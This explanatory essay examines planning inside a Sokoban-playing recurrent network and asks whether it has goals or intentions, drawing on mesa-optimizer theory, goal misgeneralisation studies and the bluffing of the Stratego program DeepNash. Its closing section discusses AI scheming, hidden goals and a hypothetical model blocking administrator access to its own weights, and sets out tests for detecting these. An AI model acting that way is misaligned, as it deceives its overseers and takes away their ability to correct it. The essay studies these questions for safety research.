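The path channels show why. A route's activation fades as the route grows, and on large boards the network cannot extend it beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Training did not require longer connections. In their later study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining the network. It then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end. Before the change, it could solve the dead-end level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

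With a larger factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer abandon wrong routes, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. If each square of extension preserved 80% of the activation, for example, less than 4% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so the activation would grow with every square. A single multiplier cannot preserve signals over arbitrarily long distances without risking such growth, and even with 1.2 the plans fade on much larger boards.

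Taufeeque and colleagues identified the fading signal and then fixed the failure by strengthening it, which is good evidence for the explanation. The repair also shows that the trained network's method depends on the size of its training boards. An ordinary route-finding program would extend a path in the same way however long the path already was.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues explain how the network builds a route for one box better than how it coordinates several boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which can save walking. The researchers cannot explain how the network decides when to switch.

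They also cannot explain some of the network's choices of route. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan even when the change does not affect which plan is best.

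Some of the 21 unlabelled channels may be involved in building the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, and the network seems to use the unlabelled channels more on difficult levels. They may contain heuristics that favour or suppress certain routes, but nobody has yet identified these heuristics.

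## Does the Sokoban network pursue a goal of its own?

The Sokoban network builds routes for boxes, drops blocked routes and acts on the rest. This does not show that it has a goal, since a system can reliably bring about an outcome without representing it. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless presented the network at a 2026 conference as a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues an objective of its own.

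### Mesa-optimizers

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Learning algorithms are optimizers in this sense because they search for weights that reduce error. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer.

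The definition requires a system to contain both a search and an objective, so good results are not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search itself, because its designer already did the searching.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, which training rewards, from the mesa-objective, which the trained network uses in its own search. The two can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for doors or for red things, and both work equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to search for red things would competently go to the wrong place.

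A system's behavioural objective is the one that an observer with perfect knowledge of its behaviour would infer. Arguably everything has one, since a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So being able to describe the Sokoban network as trying to solve levels tells us very little about whether it pursues a goal of its own.

Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that he and his colleagues had chosen a very mechanistic definition for their paper. The choice rests on the assumption that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

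### The case for calling it one

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. An earlier candidate was the transformer, which some researchers believe fits a linear regression to the examples in its input, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider that "hardly agentic". In the Sokoban network, they report a planning process and something like a learned value function.

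They list four components that every search algorithm needs. The table compares those of A\*, as used on Sokoban, with what they found in the network:

| Component | A\* | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | Positions of the whole board | No unified state; each box separately |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Kernels that extend a route to the next square |
| Heuristic for what to explore | Distance so far plus an estimate of the rest | Partly unknown; some channels seem to strengthen or weaken routes |
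| Value function for choosing a plan | Length of the finished path | Strength of the activations along a route |

The claim about a goal depends mostly on the last row. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the future reward from a position, or from taking a particular action in that position. Path channels resemble the action version because they hold a number for each direction at each square. These numbers also behave partly like values. When two directions compete at a square, the one with the stronger activation wins, and a negative activation at a wall spreads back along the route, much as a bad outcome in a search tree lowers the value of the moves that lead to it.

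Path activations resemble action values only loosely, though. An action value of 8.3 is a prediction that the agent will collect 8.3 more points, which can be checked against the points it then collects. A path activation can't be read as a number of points. It applies to one box on one square, while the reward depends on all four boxes. The squares of a single route can also have different activations, which keep influencing each other until they settle. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the effective value of a plan as "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment".

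The network has an output called the critic that predicts future reward, which the training algorithm uses to judge moves. But the critic cannot guide the planning, because the dense layer computes it after the last tick and nothing carries the result back to the ConvLSTM layers. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic works by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the reward estimate depends on the plan.

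### The step penalty and the longer route

During training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step. If path activations measured value in terms of this reward, a longer route would have a lower value than a shorter one that was otherwise as good. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations do not encode plan length. They regard this as a benign difference between the learned value function and the training reward. The network still tends to choose short routes, since these usually connect first.

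Their main evidence is the experiment with two edited routes, in which the network kept the 13-square route over the 7-square one when each lacked two squares. The longer route takes six extra pushes, which lowers the score by 0.6 points before counting any difference in the player's walking. The researchers conclude that the network truly values a plan that is close to the target more than a short one here.

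That conclusion seems too strong, because the same intervention would have the same effect on an ordinary shortest-path program. Breadth-first search also keeps the first path that reaches the target. Suppose someone stops the program and puts two partial paths in its queue of paths to extend, first one of 11 squares and then one of 5, each two squares short of the target. The program will return the path of 13 squares. We would not say it had a hidden preference for long paths. In normal use, all the paths in its queue have nearly the same length, so the first to reach the target is also the shortest.

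The network is in a similar position at the start of a level, when its routes begin from almost nothing and grow at similar speeds. On this reading, the experiment shows a different way of computing the same choice and gives little evidence of a different goal. However, the edited state may not be entirely artificial, because the network's state carries over from move to move. Unfinished routes of different lengths could therefore coexist mid-game, for example after another box moves out of the way.

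Route length is also not quite what training penalises. The penalty applies to all the player's steps, and every time a box changes direction, the player has to walk around its corner, which takes at least two steps. Suppose a box has to move four squares right and three squares down:

| Route | Pushes | Turns | Fewest steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, alternating right and down | 7 | 6 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 1.9 |
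| One up, four right, four down | 9 | 2 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 1.3 |

The route with more pushes earns more reward here. The network's bias towards straight routes may therefore sometimes fit the training reward better than a preference for fewer pushes would.

A better test would leave the network's state unchanged and use levels where the route that connects first takes more steps in total. If the network consistently took the longer route, its choices would depart from what the training reward favors in situations it could actually encounter. This still would not prove that it had a different objective, since a planner with the right objective can also make systematic mistakes when its method is approximate.

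### An objective that cannot be swapped

In a chess program such as Stockfish, the search and the evaluation of positions are separate parts. If a programmer reversed the sign of the evaluation, the same search would look for ways to lose. This separation makes it easy to identify the program's objective and where it is stored.

Nobody has found a comparable part in the Sokoban network that could be replaced to make the network push boxes into corners, or keep them away from targets, while planning as well as before. The same weights do the planning and make its routes lead boxes to targets.

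One can change where the targets are. The network reads their positions from the picture at every tick, and some of its channels mark them. But moving the targets does not change what the network is for, just as typing a new address into a car's route planner does not change what the planner is for.

A defender of the mesa-optimizer claim could reply that the definition requires an explicit objective, not a replaceable one. On the level with two equally good routes, the network kept the one with the stronger activation, so activation strength could be the objective it uses to choose. The remaining disagreement is about what "explicitly" means. Activation strength can be measured, but routes that connect a box to a target get stronger activations because of how the kernels work, and connecting them is not written down anywhere as an aim.

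The first condition, search, is in doubt too, since nobody has shown that the network compares complete plans for the whole board.

Part of the disagreement comes from a change in the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues describe mesa-optimizers in their first study as AIs "that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning", and they use almost the same words in their later study. This definition requires neither search nor an explicit objective, so the network meets it much more easily than it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Taufeeque and colleagues published the work in the 2026 conference proceedings under a title that mentions planning but not search or a value function. Bush and colleagues provide separate support for this narrower description, because they found plans that influence actions in a network they had trained themselves.

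A loose definition of a learned optimizer also includes systems that few people would find interesting. A recurrent maze network that fills dead ends technically qualifies, because it can connect any start to any target. But connecting two points is the only kind of goal it can achieve, so it is of little use for studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network has a harder task, with several boxes and irreversible moves, but its range of goals is hardly wider.

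One of the network's failures casts doubt on whether it has a single goal for the whole board. In the level where it keeps swapping two boxes on one target, it gains a point each time a box goes on and loses a point each time one comes off. These points cancel out, but it also loses 0.1 points per step, so swapping lowers its score. An agent that effectively pursued either the reward or a solved level would stop. The behaviour makes more sense if the network plans for each box separately.

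The network is a mesa-optimizer by the looser definition, but it has not been shown to be one by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The part of that case about the objective is weaker than the rest.

### Game agents that go to the wrong place

Another way to study an agent's goal is to put it in situations where two possible goals require different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that play simple video games. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimising something else. If the agent instead acts incompetently, its capabilities have failed to generalise.

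To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the agent's sequence of states and actions:

```
p_agent(τ)  = sum over rewards R of   p(τ | R) · prior(R)
p_device(τ) = sum over policies d of  p(τ | d) · prior(d)
```

The first line is the probability of the trajectory if the system pursues some reward R. The second is its probability if the system is a "device", which follows some fixed policy d. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the test reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second on average. The result depends on the priors, which are how plausible each reward and each policy is before anyone has seen the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for a small gridworld. For the larger games, they inferred a plausible goal from what the agents did.

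Those games came from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically, and the agents were feedforward networks:

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze, position | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
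| Maze, appearance | A yellow line as the target | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem (89%, n = 102) |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected all keys before opening the remaining chests |

CoinRun is the best-known case and perhaps the weakest evidence for an internal goal. The agent has to dodge enemies and obstacles on its way to the coin, so it clearly keeps its skills. But a learned habit of moving right whenever the way is clear would produce the same behaviour without any representation of the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues considered whether the agent was instead heading for the tall wall behind the coin, but their further tests supported the "move right" explanation. They also found that the critic, the part of the network that estimates reward, had learned a different proxy from the part that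 chooses moves. If the two parts respond to different things, it is hard to say what "the network's goal" is, and the network's reward estimate is a poor guide to what drives its actions.

Success rates in CoinRun are hard to interpret because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the standard way for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped up and down at the end forever with the coin to its left. An agent trained with a new method, ACE, went back for the coin in the same situation, but its overall success rate was only 65.42%.

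When 2% of Langosco and colleagues' training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere at test time. The original agent therefore failed because its training levels gave it no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, not because it couldn't recognise coins or move towards them.

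The corner-seeking maze agent is better evidence of something like a goal. The path to the corner differs from maze to maze, and an agent that always moved up and right would soon get stuck, so it has to choose turns according to where they lead. The agent that preferred the yellow gem instead shows which feature it used to recognise its target. In training the target was both yellow and a line, so the agent earned the same reward whichever feature it followed.

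In Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good policy. When there are more keys than chests, collecting them all wastes time. An agent that still does so may have come to value keys in themselves, or it may only have learned to pick up keys it comes across. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game to show that an agent's values can be easier to detect in some levels than in others. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values both keys and chests behaves much like one that values only chests. The two can be told apart in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where the agent that values both usually makes long detours.

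By this standard, the Sokoban experiments have hardly tested the network's goal. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation: training diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. Boxoban meets the first, but its generator puts targets in many different places, and each target is a single coloured pixel in the network's input, so there is no proxy equivalent to the right-hand end or the yellow gem. If several goals all lead to the same moves, success on new levels of the same kind does not show which one the network has learned.

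### The cheese-seeking network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents to find out whether such an agent has a goal inside it. The agent is a convolutional network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the Sokoban network. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In other mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner, and occasionally to neither.

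Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. A prediction that the agent would always reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the network pursues two goals and that the situation determines which one it follows.

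The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even when the number of steps to the cheese was held constant, which suggests a simpler mechanism than planning. Only the number of steps affects how soon the agent can eat the cheese, so a planner whose goal was the cheese would ignore the straight-line distance, whereas an attraction to nearby cheese would depend on it. Mini and colleagues also describe the pursuit as "perceptually activated".

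About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels are active where the cheese is. Replacing their activations with ones recorded in another maze, where the cheese was in a different place, changed the network's preferred move at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not exclusively, through the location of the cheese.

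They could also steer the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a chosen square, which makes long and short paths comparable. Averaged over 13 × 13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were hard to reach with any of these methods.

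Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations. It is safer to say that they represent where the cheese is. Editing them affects the network much as moving the cheese in the picture does, and in both cases the network often ignores cheese that appears to be far away. The edit gives the network false information about the maze but doesn't change how it responds to cheese. An edit that made the network avoid the cheese while these channels still marked the right square would be better evidence of a goal separate from perception.

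The same distinction applies to the Sokoban network. Editing its path channels changes its plan, and editing its target channels should change where it registers the targets, but neither edit would change what it does with targets once it has found them. However, the Sokoban network builds a route in its state before it acts, while Mini and colleagues' results do not establish how the maze network finds its way.

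## Why are claims of strategic intention in such networks contested?

Someone who says that a network "wants" something may be making any of four claims. The weakest is that the network plans, meaning that it forms sequences of future actions and acts on them. A stronger claim is that it has a goal, an outcome it pursues from many different starting points. The third claim is stronger again: the network intends an outcome, and acts as it does because the action should bring that outcome about. The strongest is that it acts strategically towards other agents, for example by deceiving them.

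Editing the Sokoban network's path channels changes its moves, which is good evidence that it plans. Whether it has a goal depends on which definition of a mesa-optimizer one accepts. Intention adds a distinction between what an action is for and what else it causes. Someone who drives to work knows that this wears down the tyres, but does not drive in order to wear them down. A push in Sokoban can likewise bring a box closer to a target and block a corridor. Reaching the target clearly affects the network's choice, because the network keeps routes that connect to a target and drops those that don't. The network therefore has something like intention for single boxes, if intention requires only a plan that guides action and changes when it no longer leads to the outcome. Intention may also require separate beliefs and desires, which nobody has found in the network.

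### What acting strategically would require

A system with a strategic intention would need at least three things. The first is a model of the other agent, such as what that agent knows or how it will react. The second is an aim that outlasts a single episode, because otherwise the system would have no reason to behave well now to gain an advantage later. The third is some understanding of its own situation, for example that people observe it and can retrain it.

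| Requirement | What the Sokoban network receives | What its state holds | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of another agent | Walls, boxes, targets and the player | Routes for the boxes and the player | Boxes on targets, few steps |
| An aim beyond the episode | One level at a time | Nothing from earlier levels | Results within the level |
| A grasp of its own situation | The player's square | The player's position and planned moves | Nothing that depends on who is watching |

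The list of what the state holds is incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no label. But these channels can contain only what the network computes from its pictures and weights, and the network never encountered another agent in training. Its weights persist from level to level, so it keeps its tendency to push boxes onto targets. However, it applies this tendency afresh on each level, and training never rewarded it for giving up something on one level to gain on a later one. Even within a level, the discount of 0.97 per step reduces a reward 120 moves away to 2.6% of its value.

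Some definitions of agency require the ability to interact with other agents. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes one, the "weak notion of agency" that Wooldridge and Jennings proposed in 1995, which also requires autonomy, timely responses to the environment and initiative. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The Sokoban network arguably meets every requirement of the weak notion except the ability to interact with other agents, which it cannot learn from a single-player game.

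### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this permissive way of attributing intentions the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's construction.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's policy network can play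 at a high level without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

The Sokoban network also meets this standard, since "it wants the boxes on the targets" predicts its play on most levels. The same description works for the ResNet, which has no memory between moves. The description fails when the Sokoban network endlessly swaps two boxes on one target. The intentional stance therefore justifies attributing a goal to the network on some levels but not others.

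Many philosophers want an intention to be more than a useful description. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the standard theory of agency, on which an agent is something that can act intentionally, and mental states such as goals explain its intentional actions. Mechanistic accounts therefore look for goals inside the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses one such attempt, in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from either sparse or dense training signals. Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse signals make a model goal-directed, so their classifiers can be no more reliable than that assumption.

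Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be seeking this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In Sokoban, "put each box on a target", "solve the level" and "collect reward" mostly lead to the same moves. Some descriptions still fit better than others. The endless swapping is evidence against "solve the level" and "collect reward", and further experiments could rule out more descriptions, even if they never identify a single correct one.

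### Three formal tests on one mouse

Several researchers have turned these ideas into calculations. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, and the mouse can smell which. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts from a guess about what the mouse wants, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with this goal could be more or less competent, so the method considers every level of competence and assumes that behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. The probability of moving towards the cheese is then

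e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and grows with competence. The value that best predicts this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives 80%. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction, minus what a coin toss would achieve:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Fifty moves with four options each could give a player a score of up to 69, a hundred times the mouse's maximum. The higher score would mean more evidence of a goal, not a stronger desire for it.

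Orseau and colleagues proposed the comparison of agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues later used for their game agents. In their version, a device follows a table of reactions, and the test starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M is the probability of the observed actions under each kind of description. Suppose we test the mouse ten times, with the cheese five times on each side. The agent description has one unknown, which is how often the mouse fails to go to the cheese. The device description has two, because its table has separate entries for a smell from the left and a smell from the right. Averaging over all values of the unknowns in a simplified version of the method gives:

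| What the mouse does | M_agent | M_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the cheese 10 times out of 10 | 1/11 | 1/36 | 77% |
| Finds it 8 times, with one mistake on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 65% |
| Finds it 10 times, but it is always on the left | 1/11 | 1/11 | 50% |

Describing a network as an agent works better when one goal replaces several separate rules. If the cheese never moves, we cannot tell from the trials whether a mouse is seeking cheese or turning left. CoinRun's training levels had the same problem.

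Orseau and colleagues tested the full method on a triangle they moved around a small grid with coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent description made its path over 900 times as probable as the device description did. When it turned at every wall, the device description fit better, although one might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

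Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test in 2023, which MacDermott and colleagues compare with their own measure. Both represent the situation as a graph of causes and effects. For the test, someone must first label which variables are mechanisms, such as the rule that links a move to its result. The test then considers how behaviour changes under interventions and gives a yes-or-no answer. A suitable intervention for the mouse would swap the effects of its two moves, so that stepping left takes it right. If the mouse soon reverses its choices and finds the cheese again, its choices depend on where they lead. A device that always steps towards the smell would keep missing the cheese.

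The answer for the Sokoban network would depend on whether the system includes the training process. With fixed weights, the network would almost certainly keep choosing the old moves, because its kernels encode what each move normally does. This would count against calling the network an agent. If training continued under the swapped rules, the network would probably adapt, which would favour applying the term to the network and its training process together.

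All these methods depend on someone choosing the right variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if one allows enough possible goals. A system may also pursue something that nobody thought to measure. They suggest reverse-engineering could help identify the relevant variables. Researchers have partly done this for the Sokoban network, but the dispute continues because people also disagree about definitions.

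Intentions are even harder to attribute when a second agent is involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. The first sees the second walk away from it, and the second may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the first mouse has to consider what the second expects it to do, which depends on what the second thinks the first expects. Testing the second mouse's sense of smell when it is alone could rule out that explanation. But even a mouse with an excellent sense of smell might have learned only that walking away first tends to get it the cheese, without intending to mislead anyone.

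### DeepNash and the bluffing scout

DeepNash, a program that uses a largely convolutional network to play Stratego, is a real case of this problem. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and sees where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them, and the weaker one leaves the board. A player can win by capturing the opponent's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained DeepNash by having it play against itself (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). It won 42 of 50 ranked games against human players on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game.

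In one game, DeepNash used a hidden piece to chase an opponent's colonel, as a player might with the marshal, the highest-ranked piece. The opponent brought up the spy, which can capture a marshal, and attacked. The hidden piece was a scout, one of the weakest pieces, and the opponent lost the spy. In another game, the opponent mistook DeepNash's marshal for a weaker piece, attacked it with a colonel and lost the colonel. Perolat and colleagues call this deception and bluffing, but explain that they are describing the play as a human observer naturally might.

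The network is almost entirely convolutional. Its main part is a U-Net, which uses convolutions to reduce the board to a coarser grid and expand it again, with shortcuts between matching layers. Smaller versions of the same design choose where to place each piece at the start, which piece to move and where to move it. Only the estimate of the game's outcome passes through a dense layer. The layer-by-layer description contains no recurrent part, although a passage on the training system mentions an LSTM state. The network's input includes the last 40 moves.

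DeepNash also receives a record of what the opponent can deduce about its pieces. To the opponent, each piece starts with a 1 in 40 chance of being the marshal. Once a piece has moved, it cannot be the flag or one of the six bombs. That leaves 33 possibilities, with a 24% chance that the piece is a scout and a 3% chance that it is the marshal. The researchers therefore supplied by hand part of what a bluffer needs to know. But the record contains only what follows from the rules, not what a particular opponent believes.

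Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as using neither search nor an explicit model of the opponent. This is accurate for how it learned, but the version that played on Gravon also used a two-step lookahead, which removed obvious mistakes and affected fewer than 1.5% of its turns. Another hand-written rule treated a piece as probably not a spy, for example, if it had passed up a chance to attack a known marshal. This rule helped mostly by tracking what the human knew about DeepNash's pieces, and it prevented some inconsistent bluffs.

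### Bluffing without an intention to deceive

A much smaller game shows how bluffing can arise from learning alone. Player A has a hidden piece that is strong or weak with equal probability, and can advance it or hold it back. Holding back scores 0. If A advances and B retreats, A gains 1 point. If B fights, A gains 2 points with a strong piece and loses 2 with a weak one. B loses whatever A gains. A strong piece should always advance, so A only has to decide how often to bluff with a weak one:

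| How often A advances a weak piece | B's best reply | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Retreat | 0.50 |
| One time in three | Either | 0.67 |
| Always | Fight | 0.00 |

If A bluffs one time in three and B fights one time in three, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. A program playing as A could find its equilibrium strategy by adjusting a single number, the probability of bluffing, raising it when bluffs have succeeded and lowering it when they have failed. It would then bluff at the right rate without representing B at all. B could correctly believe that a quarter of advancing pieces are weak and still be unable to tell which.

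This simple learning rule tends to cycle. A bluffs more, B learns to fight, A stops bluffing, B learns to retreat, and A starts bluffing again. DeepNash's training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, changes the rewards to penalise straying from a reference strategy, which makes learning settle on one strategy. That strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. The resulting sequence of strategies has been proved to approach a Nash equilibrium in simple games, but for Stratego, Perolat and colleagues rely on experiments.

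Equilibrium play therefore explains why DeepNash bluffs without assuming an intention to deceive. However, it explains only what training favours, not how the network chooses a particular bluff. People also learn to bluff because it helps them win, and some of them certainly mean to deceive. Stratego has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states, too many for DeepNash to store a separate number for each, so it has to work out bluffs from features of the position. These might include a prediction of what the opponent will take a piece to be.

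An experiment could test this by changing only the record of what the opponent can deduce. If the record showed that the opponent had already identified the scout, a network that depended on the opponent's ignorance should stop using the scout to imitate a marshal. That change would be evidence that the network has a simple model of what the opponent knows, but it would not show that the network aims to create a false belief. The network might just have learned that such chases work only with hidden pieces, and ordinary games cannot distinguish these explanations.

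A later Stratego program, Ataraxos, does explicitly predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using a belief network trained on games the program played against itself (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves for each arrangement and shifts its choice towards the moves that do best. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Sokota and colleagues regard this as the first superhuman result in Stratego and put the training cost at a few thousand dollars.

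When Ataraxos bluffs, simulations of how the game might continue have influenced its move, so it comes closer than DeepNash to acting on how an opponent will respond. But its belief network predicts which pieces the opponent has, not what the opponent believes about Ataraxos. Its strategy also did not adapt to Niemeijer during the series, although he could adapt to it. A program can therefore bluff at a superhuman level without an aim that lasts beyond the game.

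### Does the architecture rule out strategic intention?

One might argue that convolutional networks can't have strategic intentions because their filters respond only to local patterns. A recurrent network with finite precision is a finite automaton, but so is every computer with finite memory, including one that runs a large language model. If this ruled out strategic intention, no real computer could have it. The proof that idealised recurrent networks are Turing-complete doesn't show whether a trained network has strategic intentions, because it isn't about what a trained network computes.

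DeepNash learned to bluff with a convolutional network, however one describes its bluffs. The DRC can also learn games with other characters. Guez and colleagues trained it on MiniPacman, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze and the player can briefly attack them after taking a power pill. The DRC learned faster and scored higher than the ResNets they tried. Playing well probably requires some prediction of where the ghosts will go, but the player has no reason to represent what a ghost believes.

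Size is a more obvious limit. The Sokoban network's weights take up about five megabytes and have to encode everything it can do. Nobody knows the minimum size for a useful model of another agent, and in the small bluffing game a single number was enough to play well. But a general model of people, including what they believe about an AI system, would presumably need far more than five megabytes.

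An argument like the one for receptive fields proves that a network cannot respond to facts that don't affect its inputs. Suppose researchers plan to retrain the network tomorrow in one world but not in another. If the Sokoban pictures are the same in both worlds, the network computes the same move probabilities in both, whatever its weights are, so the plan to retrain it cannot affect its behavior.

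Training adds a further limit, because a network is unlikely to learn an elaborate model of other agents if that model never improves its reward. Researchers could remove the limits from inputs and training while keeping convolution and recurrence. They could add an opponent with hidden information, preserve the network's state between levels, and reward results over a long series of levels. The recurrent state could then carry information across levels, which would make a lasting aim easier to pursue.

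### From planning in a small network to scheming in a large one

Some people worry that a large AI system could scheme, pretending to share its overseers' aims while pursuing different ones. The Sokoban network can seem like an early warning because training by reward alone produced a planner that nobody had designed. Larger networks might also learn to plan, and they might acquire goals that nobody chose and hide them.

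The Sokoban results support only the first part of this argument. They show that reward can produce internal planning in a general-purpose architecture, but not how often this happens elsewhere. In Sokoban, a player that plans earns more reward, so training unsurprisingly favoured planning. A goal that conflicts with the reward would need some other explanation. Hiding a goal would also require the network to model its overseers and their power over it, and the Sokoban network has no information about either.

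The absence of strategic intention in the Sokoban network is not evidence that large language models lack it, because the main obstacles do not carry over. Language models have far more weights and learn from text about people, deception and AI training. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. Such a model could receive information about its overseers and its own situation, so the argument from identical inputs would not apply.

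The methods that revealed the Sokoban network's plans may also be hard to apply to language models. The network's path channels have the same layout as the board, so researchers could compare each activation with a square. A language model has no similar layout for a plan to deceive someone. Taufeeque and colleagues note that work on large language models has so far explained simpler algorithms, and that some of the most detailed explanations hold only for a particular prompt.

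Evidence of scheming would therefore have to come from the large system itself. Researchers could change only the information about whether anyone is watching and see whether the system behaves differently, or test whether it gives up reward now for influence later. If they found an internal representation of what an overseer knows, they could edit it and see whether the system then discloses something it had hidden. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would be much less informative, as MacDermott and colleagues point out.
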